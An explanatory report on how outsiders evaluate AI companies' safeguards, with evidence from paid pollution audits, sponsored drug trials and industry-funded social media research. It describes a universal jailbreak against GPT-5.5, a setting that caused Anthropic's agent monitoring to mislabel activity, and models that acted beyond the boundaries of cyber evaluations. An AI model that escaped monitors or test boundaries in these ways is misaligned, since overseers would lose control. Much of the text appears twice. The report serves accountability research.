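# Independent academic and civil society evaluation of AI companies' safeguards

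## What it means to evaluate a company's safeguards independently

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons, filter what users type, and monitor what AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) do on the companies' computers. Independent evaluation means that people who do not work for a company check whether these safeguards do what the company claims.

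Financial auditors and food inspectors do comparable work, but under rules that AI mostly lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies still took part in evaluations voluntarily at the end of 2025. At that time, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, and the few with more access had it under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw.

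The usual argument for outside evaluation is that developers have conflicting incentives, because they compete on speed and market position while also deciding whether their own products are too dangerous to release. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objecting that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts a milder argument, that outsiders bring different methods and scarce expertise and complement a company's internal safety work without replacing it.

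### Testing a safeguard and testing a model

A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure meant to reduce a risk from an AI system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "safeguards" for filters, monitors, blocking systems and other protections around a model. The first definition is broader and also covers refusal training, which changes the model itself, and limits on what an agent is allowed to access.

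In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, sorts safeguards against misuse by what they do. System safeguards stop people who already have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards stop dangerous people from getting access at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working as attackers learn, for instance by finding and fixing new jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to ignore its restrictions.

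Testing a safeguard differs from testing what a model can do. In a capability test, the evaluator wants the model's best performance, and safeguards get in the way because a refusal can look like ignorance. In a safeguard test, the evaluator acts as an attacker and studies the refusal itself. OpenAI therefore says that a capability report should explain why its setup drew out the model's strongest credible performance, while a safeguard report should describe the assumed attacker, the exact protections tested, the method of attack and the effort spent.

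The effort testers put in matters a great deal, because passing a test shows only that a safeguard can withstand that much effort. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 for cyber misuse, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that defeated the safeguards across all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that carried the pattern through long exchanges. A tester who only typed the same requests into a chat window might have concluded that the safeguards were strong.

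AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes measuring how much work an attacker must do to get past the safeguards, which is a better final measure than the percentage of requests blocked. Evaluators test each component, combine the results, and feed them into a risk model along with evidence about what the AI could contribute to an attack and who might attempt one. Evidence about the AI's contribution matters because a weak filter may be harmless on an AI that lacks dangerous capabilities.

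Evaluators ask companies for extensive access to their models and staff. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI says it wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. It also wants to talk with the company's technical staff about the protections planned for the public release.

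To find some flaws in a company's internal safeguards, evaluators need logs, documents and conversations with the people who run the system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one such flaw, which the testing organisation METR found while examining how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Changing one software setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made the activity much less likely to be monitored at all. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

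Safeguard testing is the less developed branch, perhaps because it requires all this. Brundage and colleagues found assessment of mitigations "comparatively rare" at the end of 2025. NAAIMES, a network of ten governmental members including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Kenya, has since published guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance deals largely with capability tests and excludes safeguard testing.

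### Who the outsiders are

University researchers bring new methods, and their careers reward publishing. They depend on grants and computing power, and often on credits from the companies they study. They also lack protection against retaliation, which Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, listed at the 2024 workshop among the obstacles auditors face.

Civil society groups know things that a laboratory may not, such as how a system treats speakers of a particular language or what harm looks like to the people who suffer it. But they rarely have the computing power or privileged access to investigate a suspicion about a company's systems.

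Nonprofit testing organisations specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is known for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and SecureBio for a test of practical virology knowledge. They can do work that few universities could staff, but they need early access to unreleased models, which depends on the goodwill of a handful of companies.

Commercial firms, including security companies and operators of "bug bounty" schemes that pay people for finding flaws, have trained staff and established procedures. But they need paying clients, and the obvious client is often the company being examined. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an engagement at the most basic level of assurance, lasting several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

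Government institutes can draw on secret intelligence about weapons and attackers, which no private evaluator has. AISI lists this as the distinctive contribution of state bodies. A government institute does not have to please a paying client, but it answers to a government with its own policy aims. Unless it has the legal power to demand access, it must ask companies for it, as private evaluators do.

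### What the terms have to protect

**Independence** means that an evaluator can choose its questions, reach its conclusions and publish them without the company being able to reward or punish it for the results. An evaluator can have some parts of this independence without the others.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who selects it, who pays it, and who sets the scope of its work. A company that selects its own evaluators can avoid those likely to cause it trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think such a promise is necessary but insufficient, since an evaluator may still suspect that the next contract depends on a friendly finding. A narrow scope can leave the worst risk unexamined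 even when every finding in the report is true. Independence also depends on who controls access and publication, and on the evaluator's personal ties to the company, such as shares, a former job, or hopes of a future one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts, which are harder to identify than financial ones. Formal conflict-of-interest rules now address some of these ties.

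Access deserves more weight in this list than it usually gets. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models. Across the African projects, groups that designed an evaluation without controlling the resources behind it were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the term of the grant, but they count a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them. They also discuss Meredith Whittaker's argument that relying on industry's infrastructure compromises research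 even when nobody censors it.

**Safety** means keeping dangerous details, and the models themselves, out of the wrong hands. Evaluators learn how to defeat safeguards, and in biology even their test questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish. A stolen login could help an intruder reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model with its protections removed. Tests can also go wrong without a theft. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models at two outside testing partners had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations, in which safeguards are sometimes lowered on purpose.

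**Legitimate commercial interests** cover trade secrets, launch plans and legal exposure. A competitor would learn a lot from seeing how a company trains its models. AISI gives code names to each major company and each test of an unreleased model so that launch plans do not leak. Companies also have reason to worry about legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

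Wanting to hide a bad result does not belong on this list. Charnock and colleagues hold that redactions should not conceal findings merely because they are unfavourable, and that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment. Yet they also mention exit clauses as a way to reduce that risk. Under such a clause, a developer could withdraw before the evaluator publishes, and so withhold the same unfavourable findings it was not allowed to redact.

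### Access in exchange for conditions

The company controls access to the unreleased model, the logs and the staff, and it can refuse outside evaluators access or grant it on conditions. OpenAI described one such conditional arrangement in 2025. Testers in biology and cybersecurity received models with and without mitigations. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published.

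The sample contract language that OpenAI published with that account shows fairly precisely what evaluators give up. One excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models, and any work the evaluator produces using them, as confidential and requires written approval before publication. Another exempts noncommercial research based on the publicly available version. Under the second excerpt, a researcher could therefore publish a failure found in the public product without approval, but would need approval to publish the same failure if they found it a month before launch, when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR and others that came out after such review.

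Proposals differ on how much more secrecy evaluators should have to accept in return for greater access. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and to prove first that they can keep it secure. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators access like that of staff who do similar work, and final say over their report, with the company keeping only a narrow right to remove secrets. Physical security would then provide much of the protection that companies now get from controlling publication. That seems logical to me, because a veto over an evaluator's conclusions doesn't make model weights in a locked room any safer.

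## What it means to evaluate a company's safeguards independently

In an independent evaluation of an AI company's safeguards, people who do not work for the company check whether the safeguards do what the company claims. Safeguards are the protective measures that companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, put around their systems. The companies filter what users type, watch what AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) do on the company's computers, and train models to refuse requests for help with weapons.

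Financial auditors and food inspectors do comparable work, but under rules that AI mostly lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies still took part in evaluations voluntarily at the end of 2025. Most evaluators then had only the access of an ordinary user, and the few with more had it under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw.

The usual argument for outside evaluators is that a developer has conflicting incentives, because it competes on speed and market position while also deciding whether its own product is too dangerous to release. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objecting that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum, the developers'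 own association, accepts a milder argument, that outsiders bring different methods and scarce expertise that complement a company's internal safety work but don't replace it.

### Testing a safeguard and testing a model

A safeguard, or mitigation, is a measure meant to reduce a risk from an AI system. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "safeguards" for filters, monitors, blocking systems and other protections around a model. The broader definition also includes refusal training, which changes the model itself, and limits on what an agent may access.

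Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, divides safeguards against misuse into three types in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who already have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working as attackers learn, for instance by finding and fixing new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its restrictions.

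Testing safeguards differs from testing what a model can do. In a capability test, the evaluator wants the model's best performance, and safeguards get in the way because a refusal can look like inability. In a safeguard test, the evaluator plays the attacker and studies the refusal itself. OpenAI therefore asks capability reports to explain why their setup drew out the model's strongest credible performance, and safeguard reports to describe the behaviour or attacker being considered, the exact protections tested, the method of attack and the effort allowed.

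How well safeguards hold up in a test depends heavily on the testers' effort, so passing shows only that they withstood that much effort. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 for cyber misuse, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that defeated the safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that carried the pattern through long exchanges. A tester who typed the same requests into a chat window might have concluded that the safeguards were strong.

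The percentage of requests blocked is a poor final measure of a company's safeguards. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes estimating how much work an attacker must do to get past them. Evaluators test each component separately, combine the results, and use them in a risk model along with evidence about what the AI could contribute to an attack and who might attempt one. For example, a weak filter may be harmless if the AI has no dangerous knowledge to provide.

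This is why evaluators ask companies for so much access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers even harmful requests. It also wants to talk with the company's technical staff about the protections planned for the public release.

To find some flaws in a company's internal safeguards, outside evaluators need logs, documents and conversations with the people who run the system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that the testing organisation METR found while examining how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Changing one software setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which the monitors could then miss. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge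 of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Safeguard testing is the less developed branch, perhaps because it demands all this. Brundage and colleagues found assessment of mitigations "comparatively rare" at the end of 2025. NAAIMES, a network of ten members including the United States, Britain, the European Union and Kenya, has since published guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance deals largely with capability tests and excludes safeguard testing.

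### Who the outsiders are

University researchers contribute new methods and advance their careers by publishing. They depend on grants, computing power and often credits from the companies they study. They are also vulnerable to retaliation. At the 2024 workshop where Chowdhury spoke, Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against it among the obstacles auditors face.

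Civil society groups know things that a laboratory may not, such as how a system treats speakers of a particular language or how people experience the harm it causes. But they seldom have the computing resources or privileged access to investigate a suspected problem in a company's systems.

Nonprofit testing organisations specialise. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and SecureBio has a test of virology capabilities. They depend on the goodwill of a handful of companies for the access they need to unreleased models.

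Commercial firms, including security companies and operators of "bug bounty" schemes that pay people for finding flaws, bring trained staff and established procedures, but they need clients. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an engagement at the most basic level of assurance, lasting several weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the company being examined is the obvious party to pay.

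Government institutes can draw on national security information that private evaluators lack, which AISI lists as the distinctive contribution of state bodies. They do not have to please a paying client, but they answer to a government with its own policy aims. Like private evaluators, they must ask companies for access unless they have the legal power to demand it.

### What the terms have to protect

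An evaluator is independent if it can choose its questions, reach conclusions and publish them without the assessed company being able to reward or punish it for the result. An evaluator can have some parts of this independence without the others.

A company that selects its own evaluator can avoid those likely to be critical. Payment is the concern people notice first. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues think such a promise is necessary but insufficient, since an evaluator may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favorable finding. Whoever sets the scope can exclude the worst risk, so a report can be accurate and still miss it. Control over access and publication can also compromise independence,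 as can personal ties such as shares in the company, a former job there, or hope of a future one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds political and ideological conflicts, which are harder to identify than financial ones. Formal conflict-of-interest rules now address some of these ties.

Control of access deserves more weight than it usually gets. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. In one joint test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and Britain led the testing; there is no record of Kenya running the models. Across the African projects, groups that designed an evaluation but didn't control the resources behind it reached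 partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for the term of the grant, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can withdraw them. They also take up Meredith Whittaker's argument that relying on industry's infrastructure puts pressure on researchers even when nobody censors them.

The next thing to protect is safety, which means keeping dangerous details and the models themselves away from people who would misuse them. Evaluators learn how to defeat safeguards, and in biology even their test questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish. A stolen login could help an intruder reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its protections. Tests can also go wrong without a theft. OpenAI (2026)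 disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. Such evaluations sometimes lower safeguards on purpose.

Companies also have legitimate commercial interests in protecting trade secrets and launch plans and in limiting their legal exposure. A competitor would learn a lot from seeing how a company trains its models. AISI gives a code name to each main company and each test of an unreleased model to prevent leaks. As an example of the legal risk, Charnock and colleagues cite a US court that made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

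Charnock and colleagues argue that redactions should not conceal findings merely because they are unfavourable, and that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment. But they also mention exit clauses as one way to reduce that risk. Such a clause would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, so the developer could still suppress a result that the redaction rule would not let it conceal.

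### Access in exchange for conditions

The company controls access to the unreleased model, the logs and the staff, and it can refuse that access or grant it on conditions. In a 2025 account, OpenAI said it had given testers in biology and cybersecurity models both with and without mitigations. Its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish.

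In the sample contract language that OpenAI published with that account, one excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models, and any work the evaluator produces with them, as confidential and requires written approval before publication. Another exempts noncommercial research based on the publicly available version. Under the second excerpt, a researcher could publish a failure found in the public product without asking, but would need permission to publish the same failure if it were found a month before launch, when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites reports by METR and others that were published after such review.

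Researchers and industry groups disagree about whether evaluators who get more access must accept more limits on what they publish. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and to show first that they can keep it secure. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same kind of access as staff who do similar work, along with editorial control over their report, and would leave the company only a narrow right to remove secrets. Their case is strong on at least one point, since having evaluators work in a secure room protects a model's weights, and letting the company veto their conclusions wouldn't make the weights any safer.

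### An invented case: a filter against biological misuse

Suppose a company plans to launch a new model in eight weeks. The model knows a good deal of virology, so the company has added a filter, a smaller model that scans each question and answer and blocks those that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The company wants an outside opinion before launch. (All the details and numbers are made up.)

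When a company alone chooses who evaluates its safeguards, it can invite one university team and pass over another that embarrassed it the year before, without anyone outside knowing. The evaluation is then less independent before testing begins.

Lawyers for the university and the company then negotiate terms. The team agrees to keep the launch date secret, which protects a fair commercial interest and does the public little harm. It also accepts $40,000 in credits for running the model, because its grant does not cover computing. This again affects the team's independence, since the company can withdraw the credits.

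The team wants to examine the whole chain: the filter, the account bans that follow repeated alerts, and the staff who read the alerts. The company sets the scope and agrees only to an examination of the filter. Whatever the team finds, it will not be able to judge the company's protection against biological misuse as a whole.

The team begins testing with 200 questions that an attacker might ask. With every safeguard on, the model gives useful answers to 8. This could mean that the filter works well or that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. To find out, the team needs to test the helpful-only version, which has no refusal training, with the filter off. The company's security staff decide whether to allow this, and they require the team to use company laptops in a locked room, which is reasonable given the safety risk. This version gives useful answers to 150 questions. With refusal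 training restored and the filter still off, the number falls to 60. Training therefore removed 90 dangerous answers and the filter another 52, a breakdown nobody could have worked out from the public product.

Next the team attacks the safeguards using methods it chooses itself. It asks the company not to record its prompts, because engineers who saw them could block those exact prompts and make the filter look stronger than it is. (AISI asks for such guarantees, and OpenAI has provided them to some testers.) Unrecorded use of a dangerous model is a safety concern for the company, so the team and the company agree on a log that counts alerts and keeps no text. After forty hours the team finds a wording that gets useful answers to 110 of the 200 questions with every safeguard on.

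The log contains 300 alerts from those forty hours. A real attacker might have lost the account on the first afternoon, depending on the company's bans and staff, which it had excluded from the evaluation.

The team tells the company about the hole at once, and the company decides how and when to fix it. The team then sends its draft report for review, and the company asks for four cuts: the working phrase, the score at which the filter raises an alert, the name of the unreleased model, and the figure of 110. Both sides want to keep the phrase secret because it is dangerous. The score is a trade secret that would also help attackers. The name reveals a launch plan, so the reason for hiding it ends on launch day. The figure is just a bad result. If the contract requires the company's approval to publish, the company can hold up the whole paper until the team removes the figure. If the contract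 only lets the company redact listed secrets, the team publishes the figure and tells readers what kind of material it removed.

Six months later the company has another model to test and will again decide whom to invite. One of the team's doctoral students has applied for a job there. The team knew both were likely when it chose whether to write that the filter "failed" or "showed room for improvement", even though nobody had broken a rule or asked for a favour.

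## Earlier evidence on sponsored research and paid audits

An evaluator who softens a finding to keep a company's goodwill is hard to catch, because nobody can see what the same person would have written with nothing at stake. Economists have partly worked around this problem by repeating auditors' measurements, and medical researchers have done so by comparing thousands of trials according to who funded them. Social media research is a closer parallel to AI, because the companies control the data as well as some of the funding.

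### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme there had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid them directly. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

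The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, but its rules had little effect. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Plants that still hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

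The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

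Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, but the researchers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

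The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, but auditors working under the new rules still placed 39% of particulate readings in that narrow band, compared with 14% in back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned than at plants that had hired it. The false reports therefore came largely from the terms of the work, and replacing bad firms with good ones would not have addressed that cause.

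A survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings many times the limit. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction because several comparison plants had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

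Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay began a year after the rest, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay started, but nobody randomised the timing, so the inference assumes that nothing else changed then. The same audit firms reported differently under the two sets of rules, so neither better auditors nor the extra income alone explains the result.

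Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the Gujarat reform depends on the others. If a central pool pays auditors but the plant still chooses them, lenient auditors still get the work. If an authority assigns auditors but nobody checks their work, a plant can pay on the side for a clean report. This is economic reasoning that the experiment didn't test, so the Gujarat results aren't evidence that central payment works on its own.

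### Who pays for drug trials

Nobody randomly assigns sponsors to drug trials, so the medical evidence compares trials that companies paid for with trials that others paid for. Lundh and colleagues made this comparison in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review included 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which cover more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

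Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers graded the evidence for the first figure as moderate and for the second as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

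The sponsored studies looked at least as sound as the others on the usual checklist of methods. They more often reported proper blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who gets the drug. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. The review attributes the gap to biases that standard assessments miss. For instance, a company can compare its drug with a rival drug given at too low a dose and run the rest of the trial impeccably.

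*Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* found that two diabetes drugs did less well in trials that a competitor sponsored. Companies pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to believe in, which could explain some favorable results without bias. It can't easily explain this finding, because a drug's real merits don't depend on who pays for the trial. A competitor may, however, choose a tougher comparison.

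The link between sponsorship and favourable results also varies across medicine. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, counted 11 earlier studies in surgery, of which five found a link and six did not. Mixed funding may weaken the link somewhat. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of heavily cited trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, against 80% of those that also had other funding. Both figures are high, perhaps because trials of successful treatments are cited more often.

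### Technology money in universities

Most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, but to trace funding in computer science, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) had to use professors' published CVs for *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They checked whether tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 faculty whose funding they could establish, 52% had. The figure rose to 84% when they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships. Among the 33 faculty with known funding who had published on AI ethics or fairness, 58% had received direct funding and all but one had some financial tie.

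These numbers show little more than that industry money was common. The funding of another 118 professors was unknown. The four universities are elite and attract more money than most, and the study counts a summer internship decades ago as a tie. The paper's tables also weaken the suggestion that companies were courting ethicists in particular, since 48 of the 83 AI faculty with known funding (again 58%) had received direct grants or awards. The study didn't measure whether funded researchers reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

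Abdalla and Abdalla use an analogy with tobacco to explain how funding can shape research. By 1986 the cigarette companies' Council for Tobacco Research was advertising that it had given more than $130 million to independent research, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Much of that research was sound, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. Company files produced in litigation later exposed the motive. No lawsuit has produced comparable files from technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that these companies set out to influence academics. They argue that researchers who need grants will drift towards questions the funder likes, even if nobody intends it.

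For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period covered by the journals' disclosure rules. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but a reader could have discovered a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

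Most of the industry support went to a small group. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any industry tie, and a tenth of the authors received 79% of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. But this group publishes often in the top journals and also judges other people's work there. Academic editors with recent ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles disclosed those ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had an author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

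Ties to the companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to look at users' choices, and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure shapes what spreads. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether money changed researchers' interests or went to people whose interests already suited the companies. They compared topics, not findings, so the study doesn't show that researchers with ties went easier on the companies. It probably undercounts ties, because public records revealed only 14% of the years in which editors' CVs showed company funding.

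### Research that needs the platform's permission

In 2018 two American professors, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, set up Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook data. Foundations paid for the research so that Facebook wouldn't have to, but the bigger problem was that outsiders could do little to hurry the company or to check the data it sent. The main dataset, which covers links shared on the platform, was supposed to arrive within months. Facebook and the academics then spent well over a year working out how to protect users' privacy, and the funders threatened to withdraw before Facebook released the data in February 2020. In 2021 Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left out about half of its American users.

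Researchers at New York University collected data on Facebook's political advertising without the company's permission. They recruited volunteers for their Ad Observatory project to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US election, and disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. The company said it was protecting users' privacy and complying with an earlier settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Facebook had reason to be concerned, since the settlement followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested users' data. But a senior FTC official replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

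The largest collaboration of this kind concerned the 2020 US election. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta's researchers approached two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the outside academics. In three experiments, the team changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. The changes had large effects on what users saw and how much they engaged, but no notable effect on their political attitudes.

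Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's observer. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained why he called the result "independence by permission". The academics had negotiated serious protections. They took no money from Meta, although Meta paid for the study, and they had the final say over design, interpretation and wording. Meta's executives were not supposed to see results until a few weeks before publication. Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model.

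Wagner's reasons concern Meta's control over access. Meta could refuse anything on privacy or legal grounds, and it declined to let the academics invent new features to test. The academics never held the raw data, though they could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, Meta refused to give a team individual data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team in the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

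Meta also guided the order in which the papers appeared. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. The advice was defensible, because experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, but it meant that the first headlines cleared Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and added that no serious researcher blamed social media alone.

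One of the experiments compared Facebook's normal algorithm with a reverse chronological feed and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower under the algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to calm the platform around the election, and that the published study had not reported them. They estimated from the Social Science One dataset that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% in the period when the changes could have had an effect.

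For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 59. As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes had already cut that number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap would be 22% instead of 41%. The correction may be smaller, because the drop overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. It may also be larger, because false claims about the election were probably surging at the time.

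The experimenters had partly anticipated this criticism by writing that results might differ under another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a comparison group whose treatment changed halfway through. They don't accuse Meta of making the changes to influence the study, though they note that a company that knows it is being studied could do so. The editors of *Science* printed the criticism with an editorial. According to the Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted to qualify the original conclusions more prominently than a letter would.

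Even a perfectly stable experiment would have missed some effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), by Bak-Coleman and co-authors, argues that randomised trials suit outcomes in separate individuals but are a poor guide to outcomes for a whole society, such as polarisation. A trial can change one person's feed while everyone around them stays on the old one, and only the platform can change it for everybody.

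### A civil society group that left

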